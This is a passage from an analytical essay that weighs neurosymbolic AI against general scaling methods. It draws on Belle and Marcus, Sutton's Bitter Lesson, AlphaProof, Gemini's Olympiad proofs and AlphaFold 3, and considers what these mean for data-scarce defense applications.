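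A broader definition of neurosymbolic AI weakens the claim. Belle and Marcus say that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in the spirit of neurosymbolic AI because its design includes geometric constraints, although it doesn't reason over readable statements. They also leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver. If it does, most commercial assistants are neurosymbolic and the prediction in their title can hardly fail. They are more careful about trust, writing that the approach is no "magic bullet" and that a network trained on a rule may still break it.

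Part of their case is also already out of date. Belle and Marcus cite a 2025 study by Apple researchers, one of the two in Grosof's slides, in which language models failed at puzzles requiring long, exact sequences of steps. Deng and Li (2025), in *How large language models need symbolism*, similarly wrote that language models often fail at the complex reasoning needed for innovation. Those judgments came before GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

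The best-known case against hand-built structure is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. One of his examples is a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, where statistical methods that relied on more computation beat methods that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

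One of Belle and Marcus's own examples provides more recent evidence. In 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini language model had reached the gold-medal standard. The model read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

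AlphaFold changed in a similar way. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson and colleagues (2024) describe removing much of the geometry built into the previous version. The new version handles more kinds of molecules and is more accurate on many of them.

These results show strong capability, but developers can lose useful safeguards when they remove the structure. Lean could check AlphaProof's proofs, but Gemini's needed human graders. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. The previous version's built-in geometry largely prevented this error.

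Sutton's argument also applies to some symbolic methods far more than others. He names search and learning as general methods that improve with more computing power, and a program that looks for a proof in Lean is searching. Lean's kernel contains rules of logic rather than knowledge about a subject. KAIROS's event schemas are much closer to the built-in human knowledge he warns against, and within a few years language models took over much of the work of writing them.

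Deng and Li make a narrower point that matters more for defense, where data are often scarce. They say that scaling works only where data are abundant, but that this doesn't mean it has reached its limit. The published gains of large models come mostly from fields such as mathematics and programming, where text is plentiful and a computer can often check the answer. Those gains are weak evidence that a drone could recognize an unfamiliar vehicle from a handful of pictures.
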